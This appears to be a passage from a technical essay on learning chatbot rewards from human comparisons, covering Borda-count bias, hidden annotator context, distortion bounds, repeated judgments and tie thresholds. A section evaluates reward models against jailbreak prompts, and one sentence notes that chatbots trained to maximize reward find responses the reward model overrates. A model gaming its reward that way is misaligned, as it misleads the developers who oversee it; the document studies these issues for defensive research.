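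*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the order of the rewards must match the order of the Borda counts. At the minimum of the loss, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its actual average win rate, because otherwise a small change in its reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average against the same set of opponents, so it also means a higher actual average. Ernst Zermelo derived the equality between predicted and actual wins before Bradley and Terry did, although he assumed that the model was correct.

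The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as annotator identity. They also showed that when the hidden context is the annotator, a response's Borda count is its percentile in each annotator's own utilities, averaged over annotators, so being far better than every other response raises its Borda count no more than being slightly better.

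One experiment used options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is twice its number in half of all judgments and zero in the other half. Every option's mean utility therefore equals its number, so option 0.9 is better on average than option 0.7. But option 0.7 has a Borda count of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for option 0.9. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda counts.

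Borda counts and mean utilities generally give the same order if the variation around the mean is independent and has the same distribution for every response, as in Case V. The two orders can also agree when dispersions are unequal, as they do for the three responses in the first-choice example.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which the Borda count favors a mediocre option. One third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have a mean value of 1.33, and the medium one has a mean of 1. Yet if each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others just over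 50% of the time, so it has the highest Borda count.

They also checked whether rankings depended on the opponent mix in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they estimated how much different groups valued each answer and calculated Borda counts under different mixes of alternatives. In 306 questions, some change from an even mix altered the ranking, and in 136 it altered the top answer. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the probability between alternatives was enough. These are simulated comparisons between survey answers, so they don't show how often the problem occurs with chatbot responses.

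Near-copies also change the mix of opponents. A chatbot sampled many times may produce ten paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another, and each paraphrase counts as a separate opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that uses a measure of text similarity to give less weight to responses with many near-copies. This makes the rewards less sensitive to duplicates, but the ranking can still differ from the order of the means.

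### Can any method learn mean utility?

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it raises utility by 1.2 units on average. But responses that mention it win only 20% of comparisons, so the trained chatbot would leave it out.

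If the 20% gained only 2 units, the win rate would be the same, but mentioning the grant would lose 0.4 units on average. No method could distinguish these cases using only the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that unlimited anonymous comparisons are not enough, in general, even to rank responses by mean utility. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to annotators who may choose differently when shown the same pair again, for any continuous formula linking utility to choice.

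Shirali and colleagues propose three remedies, all of which require information about the annotators. They developed the first two for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also ranks responses by Borda count.

The first remedy corrects for the shrinkage. Standard training treats the average of the annotators' win probabilities as if it were the win probability at their average reward gap. The correction adds half the curvature of the logistic function at that average gap, multiplied by the variance of the gap between annotators. Estimating the variance requires at least two labels from the same person. In a small simulation, DPO favoured a compromise between the options with the highest average reward, while the corrected version favoured those options. The correction is an approximation, and it worked better in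 the simulation when the researchers made it stronger than the theory prescribes.

Their second remedy asks one person of every type to judge each pair and uses only the unanimous verdicts. In the earlier example with gaps of 4 and −2, both types choose the first response 11.7% of the time and the second 1.6% of the time, a ratio of 7.4, or e². Dividing the exponent by the number of types gives the correct average gap of 1, but the method discards 87% of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that recovers the ideal chatbot must ignore every pair with a disagreement. The method also requires annotators' choices to vary according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If two types always chose opposite responses, there would be no unanimous verdicts.

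They tested the second remedy by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model on real chatbot responses, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO.

The third remedy is to train a separate reward model for each type of annotator and average their outputs. This uses all the data, but it takes more compute and requires knowing each annotator's type. It also requires a common unit for different people's rewards. Shirali and colleagues get one by assuming that everyone chooses equally consistently at a given reward gap, so someone who in fact chose more consistently would seem to have stronger preferences.

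*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) adds annotators' response times to the comparison data, using a psychological model in which stronger preferences produce faster choices.

### How much can be lost?

Even if the best response on average can't be identified, a method might still find one that is nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by β. A larger β means more consistent choices.

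If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Someone who would choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time has a β of about 4.6, which makes this limit 2.34.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose that 19% of people give one response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while 81% give that response 0 and every other response 0.1. With β at 4.6, every comparison splits about 50 to 50. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others has 0.08, but the win rates don't show which response is the favourite.

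Without a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda count. RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 in this example, and for large β it can be at least about β, twice the limit. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, achieves the limit exactly. Without first converting win rates into rewards, it looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix.

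Gölz and colleagues found cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to its original behaviour. In these cases, most comparisons involve a response the original chatbot almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the responses the chatbot has to choose between.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential growth to this mismatch. In a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate, if the compared responses come from the original chatbot's own distribution. Developers can therefore partly control the worst case by choosing which responses to compare.

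These ratios depend on where zero falls on each person's utility scale. If every utility in the example were 1 unit higher, the averages would be 1.19 and 1.08, and the loss would look small. Comparisons can't reveal such a shift, so the figure of 2.34 partly reflects the assumption that the scale starts at zero.

### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in 2023 to detect hidden context. Its two versions are the Gaussian reward model and a categorical model that assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utility values.

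They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A model trained on both sets of labels isn't given the instruction that applied to each pair. They measured the share of variation in utility that came from differences in the models' mean rewards rather than from the spread around each mean. For Gaussian models, the share was 89% with only the helpfulness labels, 77% with only the harmlessness labels and 53% with both, so mixing the two instructions did show up as extra dispersion.

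The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also scored responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution. For a Gaussian model, the quantile reward is

mean + Φ⁻¹(q) × dispersion

With q at 0.5 this is the mean. The researchers set q to 0.01, which subtracts 2.33 times the dispersion.

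| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

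Judging the categorical model by a low quantile instead of its mean cut its failures by more than half without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. Some of that gain made up for a worse starting point, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when judged by their means. The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

HH-RLHF has only two responses per prompt, so the network must have learned the useful dispersions from patterns across prompts. For example, responses that comply with dangerous requests win under one instruction and lose under the other. This worked for a conflict between two known instructions, but it doesn't show that the same method would correctly measure disagreement between people.

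### When should a developer penalize dispersion?

Ranking by a low quantile of reward can reverse the ranking by mean reward. X has a higher mean than Y, but Y has the higher quantile reward for any q below about 0.41. At q = 0.1, X scores −3.0 and Y scores −0.9.

A penalty makes sense if the dispersion represents possible errors in the reward model. Training a chatbot to maximize reward tends to find responses that the model has overrated. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate how much to subtract by imagining an adversary who can make the rewards worse but pays a cost for departing from the model's beliefs. If those beliefs follow a bell curve and the cost has the same weight τ as the penalty on the chatbot, the cautious reward is

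mean − variance/(2τ)

Another standard derivation, which has no adversary, adds the same term instead of subtracting it, so subtracting it makes sense only if you want protection against errors. The variance in this argument is the reward model's own uncertainty, so the argument is not a reason to penalize disagreement between people.

Fang and colleagues found that they selected better responses with their anchored model when they used lower quantiles. But they measured quality with a single separate reward model, so their test can't show whether the penalty is good for people who disagree.

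A developer may still want to penalize disagreement because bad outcomes would do much more harm than good outcomes would do good. With jailbreaks, for example, a very helpful answer to a dangerous request is still unacceptable. Fairness is another possible reason. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, favours the first response. Choosing Nash welfare is a value judgment, and anonymous comparisons don't provide the utilities needed to apply it.

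If the dispersion is momentary noise, neither reason applies. An ambiguous response does not harm the people who waver over it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that ignoring annotators' inconsistency risks treating unstable answers as genuine differences in values, and a penalty on total dispersion does treat them that way.

The strength of the penalty also matters. *RVPO* (2026) describes a training method that penalizes a response when its scores on several objectives vary widely. In tests on medical questions, performance rose and fell irregularly as the researchers increased the penalty, but they ran each setting only once. The penalty also grows without limit as the scores move apart, so a very large disagreement can outweigh everything else.

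The Pell Grant example shows that penalizing dispersion can hurt a minority. Mentioning the grant has a mean of 1.2 and a dispersion of 4.4, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. With q at 0.1, the Gaussian quantile reward for mentioning it is −4.4, even though nobody loses more than 1 unit. The large gains of low-income students count as a risk because a Gaussian is symmetric, so a long upper tail implies an equally long lower one.

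A categorical model could represent the two groups accurately, but its 10% quantile would be −1, so the chatbot would still leave the grant out. Borda-style training leads to the same result because it gives too little weight to the minority's large gains, and the quantile penalty does so by ignoring those gains or counting them against the answer. The developer could do better by having the chatbot ask whether the student needs financial aid. Most of the disagreement would then disappear, because the reward model's input would include which kind of student the answer was for.

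## What is gained by linking labels from the same annotator?

Developers who want to average annotators' preferences, personalize rewards or penalize disagreement need to know how much of the disagreement is lasting and how much is momentary noise. They can't measure this from anonymous labels, but they can by linking each annotator's labels, even with only two answers per person. Estimating a reward margin from those answers requires further assumptions about the noise.

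### Judging the same pair twice

Saravanan and colleagues describe each pair with three quantities. They score each judgment on a scale from −1 for the second response to +1 for the first, with 0 for no preference. μ is the average judgment, τ is the persistent disagreement, measured as the variance between annotators' own averages, and α is the share of judgments that express no preference.

A 60 to 40 split fixes μ at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

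α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

So α can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.96 − α.

Now suppose each annotator judges the pair again, and that the two answers have nothing in common except the annotator's lasting views. Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, which is 48% for a 60 to 40 split. One annotator's two answers disagree with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting gives

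disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators = τ/2

In the mild pair, two answers from the same person disagree 48% of the time, as often as answers from two different people, so τ is 0. In the contested pair, nobody changes their answer, so τ is 0.96. If repeat answers from the same person disagreed 30% of the time, τ would be 0.36.

The method can work with only three labels per pair: two people judge the pair, and one of them judges it again later. This is too few to learn much about any single pair, but over thousands of pairs it gives a good estimate of how much of a dataset's disagreement persists.

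A positive τ doesn't always mean that annotators hold opposite views. In the earlier case where 20% of annotators prefer the first response and the rest pick at random, repeats disagree 40% of the time and τ is 0.16, although nobody prefers the second response. The repeat disagreement rate would also be 40% if half the annotators chose the first response in 80% of their judgments and the other half chose it in 40%.

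An option to abstain would distinguish these two cases if people with no preference use it. Saravanan and colleagues proved that labels with this option identify α and μ but not τ, and that adding repeats identifies all three. Even then, α doesn't distinguish someone who finds the responses equally good from someone who can't compare them.

### How many repeats?

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for acting on these estimates. If α is above a threshold, the developer asks a further question or abstains. If only τ is above its threshold, the developer personalizes, and if neither is, the developer averages the labels. They calculate that, for one pair whose true values are at least 0.13 from the thresholds, guaranteeing the right choice with 95% probability takes about 9,100 repeated judgments, 36,300 anonymous labels and 570 labels with an option to abstain.

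Those figures are for the worst case, and ordinary sampling theory gives much smaller ones. For a nearly even split with little persistent disagreement, the standard error of τ is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of annotators who judge the pair twice. With about 160 such annotators and plenty of anonymous labels, the estimate would therefore fall on the correct side of a threshold 0.13 from the true value 95% of the time. The simplest estimate of τ is too low when there are few anonymous labels (by about 0.1 with only ten), but this is easy to correct.

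In the simulation, each pair had 512 anonymous labels, and both thresholds were 0.15. When τ and α were both 0.02, averaging was the right action. Raising τ to 0.35 made personalizing right, and raising α to 0.35 instead made asking or abstaining right. With repeats but no option to abstain, the rule couldn't recognize the pairs where it should ask a question. With the option to abstain but no repeats, it confused averaging with personalizing. It reliably chose the right action only when it had both.

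The largest simulated samples had 64 repeated judgments per pair. For a nearly even split, the standard error is still about 0.125, so a true τ of 0.02 would be estimated above the threshold about 15% of the time. The simulated annotators also behaved exactly as the theory assumes, which real ones may not.

### From repeats to a margin

Measuring persistent disagreement doesn't show how much better one response is. Thurstone's model can provide an answer if one splits the difference between two latent utilities into three parts: the margin, a lasting deviation that belongs to the annotator, and momentary noise. Suppose the deviation and the noise both follow bell curves, with variances P and N. The z-value of the win rate is then

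z = margin / √(P + N)

The share of the variance that persists is ρ = P/(P + N), which is also the correlation between an annotator's latent differences on the two occasions. Since N is (1 − ρ) times the total variance,

margin / √N = z / √(1 − ρ)

P / N = ρ / (1 − ρ)

The first formula gives the margin in units of momentary noise, and the second compares persistent variance with momentary variance. To find ρ, one looks for the correlation at which a two-dimensional bell curve predicts the observed disagreement between repeats. For an even split, repeats agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Other splits require a numerical calculation, which gives these results for a 60% win rate:

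| Repeats disagree | ρ | τ | Persistent ÷ momentary variance | Margin in units of momentary noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 32% | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 14% | 0.9 | 0.68 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 4% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 99 | 2.5 |

A 60% win rate is consistent with a margin of either 0.36 or 0.80. If the noise in the difference has a variance of 1 in both cases, annotators who judge the pair twice will change their answer 32% of the time with the smaller margin and 14% of the time with the larger. Two judgments from each of a hundred annotators would usually be enough to tell which margin is right.

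Case III needs at least four responses of varied quality, but with repeated labels from the same annotators a single pair is enough, because two observed rates determine two unknowns. The repeats measure disagreement about the pair, but they don't show how the persistent variance divides between the two responses.

Momentary noise can also serve as a common unit for different prompts. In the earlier example, responses to a poem prompt and a summary prompt had the same win rates, although the margins and dispersions were four times as large for the poem. If the noise in each difference has a variance of 1 for both prompts, repeated labels from the same annotator on a pair of neighbouring responses would disagree 8% of the time for the poem and 33% for the summary. But if annotators waver more over poems than over summaries, the unit is larger for poems and the margins are not comparable.

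The estimated margin is very sensitive to small errors when people rarely change their answers. Suppose nobody wavers over the contested pair, but 2% of clicks are mistakes. An annotator's repeated answers would differ about 4% of the time, and the formula would give a margin of about 2.5, which would reflect how often people misclick. If nobody ever changed their answer, the data would determine only the ratio of the margin to the persistent disagreement, about 0.25.

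The same repeats can imply a different margin under another model. Cattelan describes one that Lancaster and Quade proposed in 1983, in which each judge has their own probability of choosing the first response. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and their average follows the Bradley–Terry formula. A 60% win rate therefore always gives a reward gap of 0.41, however often repeated labels disagree. Repeats identify τ without any such formula, but the margin depends on which formula the developer chooses.

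### How consistent are people?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included the same six pairs twice, among many other pairs. The researchers varied the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repeats harder to notice. Fifty-two people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

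Participants almost never changed their answers on the three easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, a participant's answers matched that person's more frequent choice 86 to 88% of the time on average. Two answers from the same person on the same pair agree less often than that. For example, someone who picks one patient 90% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

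The mean and spread of these stability figures are enough to estimate how often repeats disagreed, and Thurstone's formulas then give the last two columns:

| Split | Two people disagree | One person's repeats disagree | ρ | Margin in units of momentary noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 to 37 | 47% | 21% | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 53 to 47 | 50% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 72 to 28 | 40% | 18% | 0.78 | 1.2 |

On these estimates, persistent variance is three to four times the momentary variance. All three pairs were contested, including the one with a 72 to 28 split.

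With more than two repeats per person, we can also check whether the bell curve fits. With the values in the table, the curve predicts that 34%, 37% and 43% of participants would give the same answer all 20 times. The actual shares were about 36%, 27% and 42%, which is a reasonable match for so few people.

The study offers some support for treating momentary noise as a common unit. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact and used those weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Noise of a constant size would produce this pattern, because it can reverse a small preference more easily than a large one.

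A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), suggests that noise varies between people. It analysed similar kidney choices by 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Those who took more facts into account were less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for how close each choice was. If annotators vary in this way, the noisier ones' preferences will look weaker than they are.

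Lasting views can also drift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely more on the fact they cared about most, while others changed their weights substantially. It is hard to tell whether people were refining their views or just getting tired. The changes may be larger over longer periods. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 research on public opinion, in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

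The measured persistent disagreement therefore depends on how long the developer waits between the two judgments. If the wait is short, annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it. If a third of them did this for the mild pair, repeats would disagree 32% of the time instead of 48%, and a developer would conclude that half the variance persists when none of it does. If the wait is long, annotators' real tastes may change, and the change would look like noise. Comparing repeats after several different intervals would not completely separate the two effects, because agreement falls with time both as memory fades and as tastes change.

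The order of the responses also affects how consistent an annotator looks. An annotator who always picks the response on the left looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but changes their answer every time it is reversed. Randomizing the order on each occasion makes this habit count as momentary noise, as it should, rather than as a stable preference.

Judgments of chatbot responses may be less stable than judgments about kidneys. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged a pair again made the same choice 68% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the controversial kidney pairs. But each participant judged answers to their own queries, based on their own memories, so no two people judged the same pairs. The data therefore can't show how often people disagree with each other, or how much of that disagreement persists.

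Because consistency was low, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on cases where someone had called a response much better, which left 291 judgments. This filtering makes labels more reliable, but it also removes the mildly better responses that a developer might want to distinguish from contested ones.

### Linking judgments of different pairs

Linking labels is useful even if no annotator judges the same pair twice. If each person judges several pairs of responses to the same prompt, the developer can see which preferences the same people tend to hold.

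The usual way to measure this is with tetrachoric correlations. These assume that a continuous, normally distributed variable lies behind each two-way choice, which here is the difference between two latent utilities. The win rates give the z-value for each pair. One then finds the correlation between the two differences that would produce the observed share of people who chose the first response in both pairs. When both pairs split evenly, that share is

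1/4 + arcsin(correlation)/(2π)

In the earlier example of two long responses and one short one, tastes for length differ but every pair splits 50 to 50. Among people who prefer the short response to one long response, 73% also prefer it to the other long one. Among people who prefer the first long response to the second, only 63% also prefer it to the short one. The corresponding tetrachoric correlations are 0.67 and 0.41. If the utilities were independent with equal dispersions, both percentages would be 67% and both correlations 0.5.

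Four responses form six pairs, which give six win rates and 15 correlations between pairs. These 21 quantities are more than enough for the eight unknowns that the six win rates alone could not determine. Linked choices still can't identify which response has the largest dispersion, because of the equivalent covariance matrices described earlier.

### Takane's pair-specific errors

Thurstone's original model rules out circular choices, so a single annotator who makes one refutes it. Maydeu-Olivares, in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data*, counts the patterns that the model allows. Seven responses make 21 pairs and about 2.1 million possible patterns, of which only 5,040 correspond to a ranking.

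The psychologist Yoshio Takane introduced the separate error for each comparison in 1987. With it, an annotator chooses response i over response j if

utilityᵢ − utilityⱼ + errorᵢⱼ > 0

The errors are independent of one another and of the utilities. An annotator's utilities affect all their choices, while each error affects only one. This makes it possible to estimate noise without repeating a pair.

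Circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, show how this works. Suppose annotators' utilities for three responses are independent, with the same mean and variance. If the errors have the same variance as the utility differences, 13% of annotators make circular choices. If the errors are much larger than the utility differences, each choice is nearly random and the share is close to 25%.

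The errors in Takane's model differ slightly from momentary noise. The model treats an annotator's lasting reaction to the contrast between two particular responses as error, because it affects only one pair. But if an annotator is impatient for a whole session and marks down every long response, the model treats that mood as part of their utilities. Repeating some pairs on another day would help detect both problems.

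### How many annotators does Takane's model need?

Maydeu-Olivares simulated people who each judged all 21 pairs of seven items, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between the utilities. The estimation first converted each win rate to a z-value, then calculated the tetrachoric correlation between the outcomes of every two pairs, and finally chose the means, correlations and error variances that best reproduced these numbers. Each condition used 1,000 simulated datasets.

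If all the errors had the same variance and the model assumed so, 100 people were enough to get estimates that were off by at most 2% on average and standard errors that were off by at most 7%. With 100 people, though, only one of the four tests of the model's fit worked reasonably well.

The results were much worse when each pair had its own error variance, which adds 20 unknowns. With 500 people, the average errors in the estimated error variances ranged from 6% to 28%, and some standard errors were more than 20% too small. With 1,000 people, the bias was at most 11% for the error variances and 2% for the means and correlations. The simpler model did better with 100 people than the more flexible one did with 500.

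These percentages describe bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over many samples. The error in a single study could be larger. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández also warn against generalizing from one set of true values and recommend that researchers simulate their own design before relying on its estimates.

Assuming equal error variances would save a developer a lot of money. A hundred people judging 21 pairs each supply 2,100 labels, compared with 21,000 from a thousand people. But the assumption may not hold for chatbot responses. Two versions of the same answer that differ by one sentence are probably easier to compare than a poem and a refusal, so the errors would be smaller for the similar pair.

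### What rankings reveal

Ranking links an annotator's judgments with less work, because one ordering of three responses contains the results of three comparisons. There are six possible orderings, and their shares must add up to 100%, so rankings from many people give five independent numbers. These can be the three pairwise win rates and, for two of the responses, the share of people who ranked each one first.

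With free correlations, three responses have nine means, variances and covariances in total. Fixing five of them by convention leaves four unknowns. Three win rates are too few to determine these, but rankings provide five numbers, one more than the number of unknowns, so the extra one can be used to test the model.

In the example with two long responses and a short one, 73% of annotators would rank the short response first or last, and 27% would rank it in the middle. The middle share would be 33% if the utilities were independent and had equal dispersions. If there are distinct types of annotator, rankings can also help to recover them.

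A single ranking from each person doesn't separate lasting taste from momentary noise, because a ranking can't place A above B, B above C, and C above A. If an annotator temporarily overrates a response, the error affects how that response compares with every other one, just as a lasting preference would. Separating the two requires some annotators to rank the same responses again.

A developer also needs several annotators for each prompt. For InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to rank four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, but if only one person ranks them, every observed win rate is 0 or 100%, and the top response might be one that only that person likes.

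One person's ranking of the responses to a prompt fits any set of dispersions if the means are in the right order and far enough apart. We therefore can't infer any dispersion for that prompt from the ranking, even if the same person ranks more responses. Having them rank the same responses again could show how much their own judgments vary, but not how much other people disagree.

Linking each annotator's judgments across prompts can reveal general tastes. If some annotators nearly always prefer the longer response and others nearly always prefer the shorter one, a developer can infer that annotators disagree about length, even if no two of them saw the same prompt. This works only for features the developer has thought to measure, and only if tastes carry over from one prompt to another.

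Boerstler and colleagues used a similar approach to study choices between kidney patients, whose features are easy to list. They trained separate models on each participant's choices, most of which involved randomly generated patients, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair. In the larger study, models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, models trained on different sessions from the same simulated person agreed on 89%.

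The seven-point gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how much people's lasting views differ. The comparison between different people used models fit to all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within one person used models fit to a single session each, which had more random error. A fairer comparison would fit every model to one session.

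## Can ties, graded preferences and ratings pin down the dispersions?

Developers can learn more than a win rate by asking annotators to judge a pair twice, or by letting them say more in a single answer, for example that two responses are about equal or that one is much better. Such answers depend on thresholds. An annotator calls a tie when the difference between two latent utilities is too small to matter. If this threshold is the same for every pair, it can serve as the missing unit, and a developer can use it to measure both the margin and the difference variance, even with anonymous labels.

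### Ties

Suppose annotators prefer the first response when its utility is higher by more than t, prefer the second when its utility is higher by more than t, and otherwise call a tie. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Then

share preferring the first = Φ((margin − t)/s)

share preferring the second = Φ((−margin − t)/s)

Let a and b be the z-values of these two shares. Adding them gives a + b = −2t/s, and subtracting them gives a − b = 2 × margin/s. Therefore

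s = −2t/(a + b)

margin = −t(a − b)/(a + b)

The two earlier accounts of a 60% win rate predict different shares of ties. The first has a margin of 0.36 with dispersions of 1 and 1, and the second has a margin of 0.80 with dispersions of 3 and 1. If t is 0.5, the first account predicts that 46% of annotators prefer the first response, 27% call a tie and 27% prefer the second. The second account predicts 54%, 12% and 34%. It predicts fewer ties because fewer annotators have a difference close to zero. About 75 judgments would usually be enough to tell the accounts apart.

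With only one pair, the formulas give the margin and s as multiples of t, so a low share of ties could mean either that opinions vary widely or that annotators rarely call ties. Pairs can be compared with each other only if they share a threshold. Ties also leave two earlier problems unsolved. They measure the total variance of the difference but not how much of it persists. They also depend only on differences between utilities, so they can't show which of two responses people disagree about.

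But ties do make up for the shortage of win rates when utilities may be correlated. With t as the unit, four responses have nine unknowns (three margins and six difference variances), and their six pairs supply 12 independent shares, two per pair.

### Six universities

Cattelan analyses a survey of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities in pairs, saying where they would rather spend a semester abroad. They could also say that they had no preference. Applying the formulas to four of the pairs gives:

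| Pair | Prefer first | No preference | Prefer second | s | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Paris | 186 | 26 | 91 | 8.5t | 3.5t |
| Barcelona, Stockholm | 172 | 41 | 90 | 5.5t | 1.9t |
| St. Gallen, Barcelona | 144 | 25 | 134 | 9.6t | 0.4t |
| Barcelona, Milan | 132 | 67 | 104 | 3.5t | 0.4t |

Among the students who stated a preference, 67% preferred London to Paris and 66% preferred Barcelona to Stockholm, so a model that ignored ties would give the two pairs nearly the same margin. When ties are included, London's margin is almost twice Barcelona's. For London and Paris, the z-values are 0.289 and −0.523, which sum to −0.234, so s = 2t/0.234 ≈ 8.5t. But the two pairs' values of s differ by a little under two standard errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

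The last two pairs differ more clearly. Both are close contests, so forcing annotators to choose would give almost no information about dispersion. But 22% of the students had no preference between Barcelona and Milan, compared with 8% for St. Gallen and Barcelona, a gap of nearly five standard errors.

Cattelan fits a version of Thurstone's model with the same tie threshold and the same s for every pair, so the predicted share of ties depends only on the margin. The estimates imply 12% ties for both of these pairs. Either s or the threshold must vary across pairs.

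If the threshold is constant, the ties let us run the earlier test of independence, in which three sums of difference variances should be equal. For Milan, Barcelona, St. Gallen and Stockholm, the sum is 34t² when Milan is paired with Barcelona and St. Gallen with Stockholm, and 105t² and 119t² for the other two pairings. Sampling errors of 20 to 30% are too small to explain this gap. Differences among students in how much they wanted to go to a Latin country would produce this pattern. Cattelan also uses the distinction between Latin and other countries to explain the choices.

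But another of Cattelan's results makes this explanation less convincing. Students with good Italian valued Milan about 1.0 higher than other students, and students with good Spanish valued Barcelona about 0.8 higher, in a model where the tie threshold is 0.16. Those two groups should disagree about Barcelona and Milan, which would make s large for that pair. Perhaps many of the 67 students without a preference spoke neither language and had not thought much about either city.

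One could instead assume that s is the same for every pair and the threshold varies. The threshold for Barcelona and Milan would then be 2.7 times the threshold for St. Gallen and Barcelona. Checking whether the margins add up can't show which assumption is right, because they approximately add up under both. With a constant threshold, London leads Paris by 3.5t and Paris leads Stockholm by 4.0t. These leads total 7.4t when added before rounding, and London's measured lead over Stockholm is 7.7t. With a constant s, the two leads total 0.99s and the measured lead is 1.07s.

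### Slightly better and much better

Grades add further thresholds. With the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 that Zhang and colleagues used, the two accounts of a 60% win rate predict these answers:

| Answer | Margin 0.36, dispersions 1 and 1 | Margin 0.80, dispersions 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First much better | 21% | 41% |
| First slightly better | 25% | 13% |
| Tie | 27% | 12% |
| Second slightly better | 18% | 11% |
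| Second much better | 9% | 23% |

Strong preferences on both sides indicate a large s. The share of annotators whose difference exceeds a given cut-off has a z-value of (margin − cut-off)/s, so plotting the z-values against the four cut-offs gives a straight line with a slope of −1/s. Two points determine the line, and we can use the other two to check whether the bell curve and the cut-offs are right.

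Grades also make each judgment more informative. If the cut-offs are known, estimating s for the second pair with a standard error of 10% takes about 730 judgments when annotators can only choose a side or call a tie, and about 210 when they can use all five answers.

Fixing one cut-off at 0.5 is a normalization that sets the unit, but also fixing the other at 1.5 assumes that people's significant preferences start at three times the difference at which their slight ones do. If the true ratio is different, the fitted dispersions will be wrong.

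Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid this assumption by learning the cut-offs from the data. Their model uses the same cut-offs for every pair and a logistic curve of fixed width, so each response has only a reward and no dispersion, and the model can't represent the second column of the table. If the curve and cut-offs fit the first column, a reward gap large enough to give 41% for "first much better" gives only about 3% for "second much better", when the true figure is 23%. A model could include both learned cut-offs and separate dispersions, but neither group combines them.

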